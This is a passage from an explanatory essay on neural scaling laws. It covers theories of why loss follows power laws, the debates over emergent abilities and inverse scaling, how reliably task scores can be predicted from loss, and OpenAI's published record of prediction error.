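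The theory does explain why the line is so long. Halving the cell size in 53 dimensions takes 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, times as many parameters, so any change that depends on cell size will be spread over an enormous range of model sizes. The theory also allows the line to bend. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data may be thin in some directions, like a pancake, and that only very large models would begin to resolve its thickness. The dimension would then be higher and progress slower.

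*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the amount of data. The model predicts the value at a new point from the nearest training point, and the distance between them shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. In 50 dimensions (d = 50), ten times as much data brings the nearest example only about 5% closer. The proof assumes that new points come from the same distribution as the training points, so it predicts better interpolation but gives no guarantee for questions off the surface the training data covers.

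Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a power law from feature frequencies alone, using a learner that only memorises. Each example has one feature that determines the right answer, and the learner gets it right if it has seen that feature before. When the features follow a Zipf distribution, like words in a text, the k-th most common one appears in proportion to k^(−(1+a)). The learner's error after D examples then falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), because there are always rare features it hasn't seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that the power law depends on this distribution, since the same learner's error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/K), if all K features are equally common.

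Hutter's model is far too simple for language, but it shows that a straight line on logarithmic axes is not evidence of understanding, since a lookup table also produces one. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's case with artificial data in which the answer depends on rules nested inside other rules. With such data, the learning curve can be S-shaped instead of straight. The learner makes little progress until it has enough data to infer the rules, and the amount it needs grows exponentially with the number of nested levels.

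*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the scaling theory most relevant to abilities. It proposes that a model learns in all-or-nothing pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. In this theory, the model learns the most frequently useful quanta first. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after the model has learned n quanta, the remaining excess loss is proportional to n^(−α).

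Take α = 1, so that usefulness falls with the square of the rank. The most useful quantum then applies to 61% of the text, the next to 15%, and the tenth to 0.6%. Suppose that learning any one of them takes 1,000 parameters and 100 relevant examples. The excess loss is proportional to the share of text that still needs an unlearned quantum:

| Quanta learned | Text still needing an unlearned one | Parameters | Examples |
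|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 20,000 | 66,000 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 40,000 | 263,000 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 80,000 | 1,053,000 |

When α = 1, doubling the parameters halves the error, but data has to quadruple for the same effect because the quanta further down the list turn up less often. The model fails completely on the thirtieth quantum up to 30,000 parameters and succeeds completely afterwards, while the average error over all quanta declines smoothly. The exponent for real language is much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and at that rate halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

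They first checked the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles with Zipf frequencies. Networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. They then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 of its predictions by the parameters each one depended on. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, and the expected slope was −1.08. The difference is within their margin of error, but they put that margin at 0.2 or more, so the test could hardly have failed. Predictions for most tokens improved gradually across several model sizes, and they consider the assumption that everything comes in discrete pieces their riskiest.

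A sharper test is to compare the exponents for data and parameters. The model implies that the data exponent equals α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α, the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that the data exponent was larger. It is smaller in the published Chinchilla constants but larger in the refit.

If Michaud's model is roughly right, it predicts more than a lower loss. Anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast when models would acquire it. But a skill that never helps to predict the text would never be learned. Scaling would therefore keep adding abilities drawn from the training data, which is close to what *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls "broader narrow intelligence". Researchers who see a path to general intelligence can reply that some of these abilities may be skills for acquiring other skills, like GPT-3's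 ability to learn from examples. Michaud's model neither includes such skills nor rules them out.

*Networks learn strong patterns faster than weak ones.* Each training step shifts a network's predictions in certain patterns, whose strengths form a spectrum. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, the blogger Beren (2025) similarly argues that the shape of the curve comes from the dataset, and that the network learns the dataset's largest patterns first. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure, with little compute, how far down the spectrum a network is working. Their score is the average strength of the patterns in which error remains, weighted by each pattern's share of the error. Suppose there are two patterns, with strengths 0.9 and 0.1. A network with 90% of its error in the strong pattern scores 0.82. Once it has learned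 that pattern and 90% of the remaining error is in the weak one, it scores 0.18.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of various sizes on a set of simple stories, and other networks to predict the pixels of small images. The score fell during training in every case, and larger models reached lower values, so they were still learning from patterns too weak for the smaller ones to use. This fits Gwern's picture of the last bits. But a pattern can be weak because it is subtle or because it is rare, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. The experiments were also small, and they measured progress on the training task without testing the models on unfamiliar tasks.

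The most successful quantitative prediction so far also derives the exponent from properties of the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with more training data, using two measurable properties of language: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with a longer context. The paper reports a close match on children's stories and Wikipedia text without fitting any constants. If the match holds at larger scale, it will give a much better reason than curve-fitting to expect the trend to continue, though the method still predicts only loss on the same kind of text.

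These mechanisms can't all be the main one, and the curve doesn't show which one is. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) even derives a power law from obstacles of varying height that training has to overcome, without assuming a power law in the data.

### Do large models converge on one picture of the world?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks scale, even between models of images and models of text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This would support the argument for a path to general intelligence on a point that theories of loss don't address, because a model of the world behind both pictures and sentences ought to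 be useful outside the training data.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks represent each test item with a longer list of numbers, and the longer the lists are relative to the number of items, the more resemblance arises by chance. Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

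To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, pictures no longer lined up with their own captions. They recomputed the similarity many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Agreement about which items are near neighbours remained, but agreement about how far apart those neighbours are did not. An image model and a text model might both place wolves next to dogs but differ on the distance between them and on the overall arrangement.

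Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) regard global convergence as an open question because, as they show in *From Plato to Aristotle*, correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend in the global measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

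Even if models do converge, reality may not be the cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and offers a more modest reading in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. A language model's observations are generated by people writing, so models trained on the same text can agree about a great deal, including the text's mistakes.

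### Those who think scale is not enough

Before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." (large language models), according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He objects to the training task. A person who watches a glass slide off a table expects it to fall without predicting the shape of every splinter. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, likewise predicts a summary of what comes next and discards unimportant detail. He wants to join it to a system that acts and learns from the consequences, and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such world models. One version has let a robot move unfamiliar objects on command. He still held his view of LLMs in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy quoted him in *For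 Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* as calling them "not a viable path".

Ilya Sutskever's doubts are harder for believers to dismiss, because he used to be one of them. Gwern quotes him explaining that the field had the ideas all along but lacked data, compute and conviction. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, now divides the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and says that it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason is that today's models generalise much worse than people do. Transformer gives the example of driving, which its writer learned in little more than 50 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

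Patel's believer replies that a human learner doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already encoded hundreds of millions of years of experience in the genome, while pre-training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood learning. That may explain why models need so much data, but a method that needs thousands of examples will still struggle with tasks that people have left little record of doing, such as running a project over several months.

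Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since before ChatGPT that language models are unreliable because they lack proper abstraction. In his view, they learn patterns from examples instead of rules that hold for every case, so they fail unpredictably on unusual cases. He thinks the remedy is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. In 2026, his *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presented OpenAI's chief executive as having come to agree with him. In the remark Marcus quotes, Altman bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on today's as much as today's improved on its predecessor, but he didn't say that AGI depends on it. Marcus has kept to his position. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that he disputed that GPT-6 Astra qualifies.

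The usual answer to Marcus is that the failures keep disappearing. Patel recalls that the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out ChatGPT's lack of common sense about a month before GPT-4 handled his examples correctly, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it has at least some ability to abstract. But developers no longer rely on scale alone. Astra needed special software around the model to reach its best score, and reasoning models get much of their ability from post-training. These systems are therefore evidence against the prediction that language models would stall, but they also give some support to critics who predicted that bigger pre-training runs wouldn't be enough.

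Gwern separates a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. The strong hypothesis is that researchers already have an architecture that scales, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train it at larger sizes. The weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, is that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale once they have it. LeCun and Sutskever both want large computers, so they are disputing the strong version. Patel's 2023 estimate of a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 doesn't depend on the strong version, because it counted algorithmic progress and better hardware along with scaling.

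Researchers disagree about how large the missing pieces are. The clearest candidate for a missing piece is learning on the job. Transformer points out that a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so whatever it learns during a task has to fit into its input or into notes. If that is enough for a model to master an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, as an apprentice might, LeCun and Sutskever will have lost their best argument.

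## Does lower prediction error bring more ability at particular tasks?

People use language models to answer questions, do arithmetic and write programs, so a lower loss matters to them only if these abilities improve as loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues left open in 2020 whether they do. Researchers have since compared loss with scores on dozens of tasks. The average score over many tasks usually improves steadily as loss falls, but scores on single tasks often stay flat, jump or get worse.

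### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples from published results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

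An early result on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training task was the cause. They suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which kept the ordinary left-to-right design, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it beat chance.

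A flat line therefore doesn't show whether larger models will manage a task, since a task they will soon manage looks the same at small scale as one they never will. Wei and colleagues also warned that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for instance, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and less than a tenth of the parameters.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

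In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had created the jumps by their choice of score. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that mistakes at different positions are independent. It then gets an answer of n tokens entirely right with probability pⁿ:

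| Accuracy per token | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Judging by the last column, the model seems to learn almost nothing as its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%. The score then rises from 12% to 82% as accuracy per token goes from 90% to 99%.

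When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the loss on each of these tokens falls from about 0.105 to about 0.010. If such answers make up one token in a thousand of the held-out text, the average loss falls by only about 0.0001.

Researchers can test the theory by giving models partial credit. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that when Schaeffer's team did this for addition, the number of correct digits rose gradually with model size. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

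Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because they apply a threshold to a quantity that changes continuously. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this mechanism in general form. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 35%. If the wrong option stays at 35%, raising the right one to 34% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 36% makes the answer correct. Scores on a test made of many similar questions can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. Mixing easy and hard questions can also make the total score misleading.

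Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the score, and found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were near chance. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

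The dispute matters less to someone who needs the whole answer to be correct. An accountant can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for her the ability still appears late and suddenly. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, small models already show measurable early signs of the ability, and a forecaster who tracks partial credit has some chance of predicting it.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

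Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted each score against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a large model with the same loss.

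On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The format of the questions can't fully explain the difference, because scores on a reading test with nearly the same format as MMLU improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four are harder.

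To check whether scoring was responsible, they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave the right option, and it showed the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer's explanation would lead one to expect. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of

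(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and before the threshold the models did no better than that. They had learned to spread their guesses evenly, which improves the score without any knowledge of the answers.

This is good evidence against the view that scoring explains every jump, but it covers only the two exams. Du and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where all-or-nothing scoring would most naturally explain a jump because a model has to get a chain of steps right.

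Their experiment also shows how easily a forecaster could miss such a threshold. The 28 models with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens stayed close to chance on all four datasets, so a forecaster who had only those models would have seen no upward trend on any of them.

Later reviews take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but says that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that when researchers train the same model repeatedly with different random starting values, the results can form two clusters, one with the ability and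 one without it, even though the distribution across many runs changes gradually with model size. A study with one run per size would then show a jump whose position depends partly on luck.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scores can also fall as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a contest that offered cash for tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the entries on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, all in the lowest prize tier. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

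McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- *Memory overrides instructions.* When a prompt asked for an exact copy of a sentence with a spelling mistake in it, larger models corrected the mistake more often.
- *Models imitate people's errors.* Given "if P then Q" and told that Q is false, a model should conclude that P is false. Larger models did worse at this, possibly because the training text contains the same faulty reasoning.
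- *An easier task gets in the way.* In one set of questions, the contestants had inserted "not", and a model could go wrong by answering the original question.
- *The examples mislead.* A prompt showed several bets in which the sensible choice had also paid off, then asked about one in which it had not. Models could wrongly judge the last bet by its outcome.

These cases are a problem for the argument that lower loss brings more ability, because better prediction may itself cause the failure. Most people who start a famous quotation give it its usual ending, so a model that predicts human text better has a stronger tendency to do the same, even when the user has asked for a different ending.

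Many of these trends didn't last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the 11 tasks with PaLM models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest, and performance still got worse with scale on only four. They think a middle-sized model can notice the easier task but can't yet ignore it. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a task with instructions hidden in the input, where models first improved with scale and then got worse. A forecaster who relies on small models can therefore get even the direction of a trend wrong.

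More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems. The small models averaged 66% on these problems and the large ones 42%. But the researchers picked these problems because the small models had done better on them. This exaggerates the gap, because small models will win on some problems in any large collection by luck. The result suggests exceptions still exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

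### How many tasks scale predictably?

The most optimistic and most pessimistic answers come from the same data. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They related the average share of wrong answers to the loss L by

error = ε − k e^(−γL),

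where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, this becomes the all-or-nothing formula above. Gadre and colleagues let the data set all three.

They then predicted the average error of their largest models on 17 tasks, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute. Predictions for single tasks were much worse:

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (what happens next) |
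|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

The figures are the size of the miss as a share of the true error rate. For example, a prediction that a model will get 54% of the questions wrong is an 80% miss if the model actually gets 30% wrong.

The averages are impressive, with two qualifications. First, when Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the forecast for RedPajama was off by more than 10% instead of 0.05%. Second, they chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models beat chance by ten points. That is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it leaves out tasks that only larger models can do. They report that adding tasks such as MMLU, on which their models were near chance, doesn't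 invalidate the result. This is to be expected while those scores stay flat, because a constant score doesn't disturb the trend in the average, but a sudden rise at larger scale would disturb it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks. They looked for tasks whose scores follow a straight line once the loss has gone through a simple transformation like the exponential in Gadre's formula. They found 18, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups:

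- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with too much scatter to predict well.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score follows an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extend from its flat early part.

Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Researchers need to measure loss on the same text to compare models trained on different collections. When that text was C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama showed the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag score. When it was computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama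 models looked better with one held-out text and the C4 models with the other.

Both graphs used the same model answers and differed only in the measure of loss. The results probably look different because training on C4 prepares a model poorly for code. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code even if it handles ordinary English well, so its task scores look high for its loss when they are plotted against code loss.

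Changing the experimental set-up also changed some trends. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another team, led by Ian Magnusson, on ten shared tasks. The two teams' trends clearly differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, where the teams offered different numbers of answer choices, the score changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean line in Magnusson's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's results showed a trend but Magnusson's did not, apparently because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

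The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as permanent. None of Gadre's models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the 28 irregular tasks may have been too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues note that their data come from only two projects, which may share unnoticed biases, and they claim only that these scaling laws are unreliable "under current practice". Neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, but training them became routine as methods improved, and the same could happen with forecasting task performance.

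### When equal loss means equal ability

The best evidence for a tight link between loss and ability comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They then changed one part of the training setup at a time and retrained.

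The two losses were related by a power law with an added constant. Changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once or the training settings barely moved the curve. Replacing Llama, which has the standard transformer design, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, moved it only slightly. Changing the training text moved it a lot. These results are for models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens:

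| Training text | Model | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on correct answers, five tests | Loss on correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
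| | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and models trained on C4 predict ordinary text about equally well, averaged over five collections. But the FineWeb-Edu models do far better on the test answers, especially on MMLU. Models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on ordinary text, yet they do worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models.

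With the training text held fixed, then, loss is a good summary of how a model will do. This is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models at the same loss, while a forecaster wants to know what will happen at a lower loss that no model has reached. Every model with a given loss may have the same abilities even if those abilities change abruptly as the loss falls. Similarly, water at 80 °C behaves the same whatever stove heated it, but someone who had only measured water between 20 °C and 80 °C would have no reason to expect it to boil at 100 °C. Du and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment, where models of all sizes fell on one curve and that curve had a threshold. Lourie and colleagues themselves rely on this link between loss and ability, the "perplexity-capability correspondence", in their 2026 study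 of small models, while accepting that the abilities may be hard to know in advance.

The two studies also used different measures. Lourie and colleagues used test scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the loss on the right answer, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. Their Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions called ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the right answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, gives a more extreme example from OPT, an older family of models. The loss on answers to MMLU mathematics questions fell from 3.1 in the smallest model to 2.1 in the largest, but accuracy stayed near 20%, slightly below chance.

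Learning the answer format could account for the whole improvement in loss, which is a simpler explanation than Marín's conclusion that the models learned to be confidently wrong. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to a probability of about 4.5% for the right answer, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. If the answers were single letters, a model that had learned only to reply with A, B, C or D would reach 25%. The study is also weak evidence because it has one author, used 250 questions and tested models that were already dated when he ran the experiments in January 2024.

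The correspondence between loss and ability holds only when the training text stays fixed. If a company changes its data from one model to the next, equal losses may not mean equal abilities. This matters for any series that spans generations of models, such as the one OpenAI has published. If educational pages bring more ability at the same loss, a developer can also use them to improve a model in ways that the loss curve doesn't show.

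### Which abilities, and when?

Average error can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill abruptly, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. Suppose a network learns ten tasks this way, at evenly spaced levels of loss. Swapping the order of any two wouldn't change the average. A forecaster could therefore predict the average perfectly without knowing whether the network will next learn to translate poetry or plan an experiment. Showing that one common ability underlies the ten scores would also take evidence beyond the smooth average.

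This weakens the argument from a smooth loss curve to general capability. The curve gives some reason to expect that further scaling will improve performance on a broad set of tasks like those already tested. But general capability also requires the particular abilities that today's models lack, and the average across tasks doesn't guarantee that scaling will bring them. The evidence doesn't rule them out either, as the Word in Context results showed.

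Even if someone knew the exact loss at which an ability appears, it would still be uncertain when a model would reach it. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 1.90 on Chinchilla's text. With the published Chinchilla constants, a developer who splits compute well between model size and training data reaches that loss at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the refitted constants, which describe the same experiments, it takes more than ten times as much compute. In practice the threshold is also unknown beforehand, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it.

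## What does OpenAI's published record of prediction error show?

Outsiders got a chance to look for such thresholds in commercial models on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's Pachocki published a graph of the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model is a model after pre-training and before post-training. Pachocki matched several levels of loss to new abilities and predicted that more abilities would appear as the loss keeps falling. His proposal to use perplexity as a shared benchmark for general intelligence is based on this record.

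### What OpenAI measured

The test text is computer code that OpenAI wrote for its own use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. OpenAI's researchers already favoured this test when they built GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* annotates a conversation in which they call the codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. They also joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its prediction error on the single repository that holds the company's code. So OpenAI probably didn't choose this test in 2026 just because it made recent models look good.

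Pachocki gives approximate figures:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability he associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
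| Forecast | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that he doesn't name |

(The probabilities assume natural logarithms. Each is the probability that would give that loss if the model assigned it to every correct token.)

Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by another 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76. The forecast is for a further fall of 0.06 to 0.08, about as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

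The series has no figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, Pachocki explains, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general abilities, given what they trained on. The same problem could affect the later models. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text, and the graph would overstate the general improvement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss can perform very differently on tests if they trained on different text. Pachocki suggests also comparing models on general text. Publishing those figures would show whether the recent fall in loss extends beyond code.

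### How much of the shape is real?

Mowshowitz sees almost no change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss then drops sharply over the releases up to GPT-6.2, and a newer internal OpenAI model scores lower still. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this pattern is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges the held-out set is small.

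Even if the test set was small, chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.15. Suppose the score for a single token has a standard deviation of 2. If the tokens were independent, the random error in the average over n tokens would be 2/√n, which is 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. The true error would be larger because code is repetitive. But every model was tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file would raise all their scores and have less effect on the differences between them. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code is unrepresentative.

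The age of the snapshot could also matter. Programmers adopt new libraries and habits every year, so if the snapshot contains recent code, newer models would predict it better partly because their training data is more recent.

Mowshowitz is also concerned that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onward. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total loss of 225. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but a loss of 1.00 per token. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress in the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

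Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies might report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the file's total by its length in bytes, so both models in the example would score 0.32.

### Flat loss and rising ability

If the flat stretch is real, it counts against reading intelligence directly off the graph, because OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger size of GPT-4.5 as the exception.

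Scaling laws predict loss from resources, so the flat stretch doesn't contradict them. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI turned to post-training for GPT-5 and trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because chips were short. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that the next step on the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

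GPT-4.5 is the most informative point on the graph because its loss was low for its date. By Mowshowitz's account, its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which came out after loss had started falling again. Yet many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. You believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, even though the graph measures loss on code. Within months, GPT-5 set a new state of the art despite using less training compute than GPT-4.5.

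Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5 had abilities that OpenAI never drew out. Epoch AI gives this some support, saying that post-training a model of that size would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. OpenAI could test this claim by giving the base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 the same post-training. If GPT-4.5 was still much weaker than GPT-5.5, equal loss on this code would not mean equal underlying ability.

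### Steep loss and mixed results

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. The graph can't show how much each cause contributed because it plots loss against release date and leaves out the compute used for each model.

It is also unclear whether usefulness rose as steeply as loss fell. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz agrees that the new model is intelligent but thinks it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he mostly kept using a Claude model.

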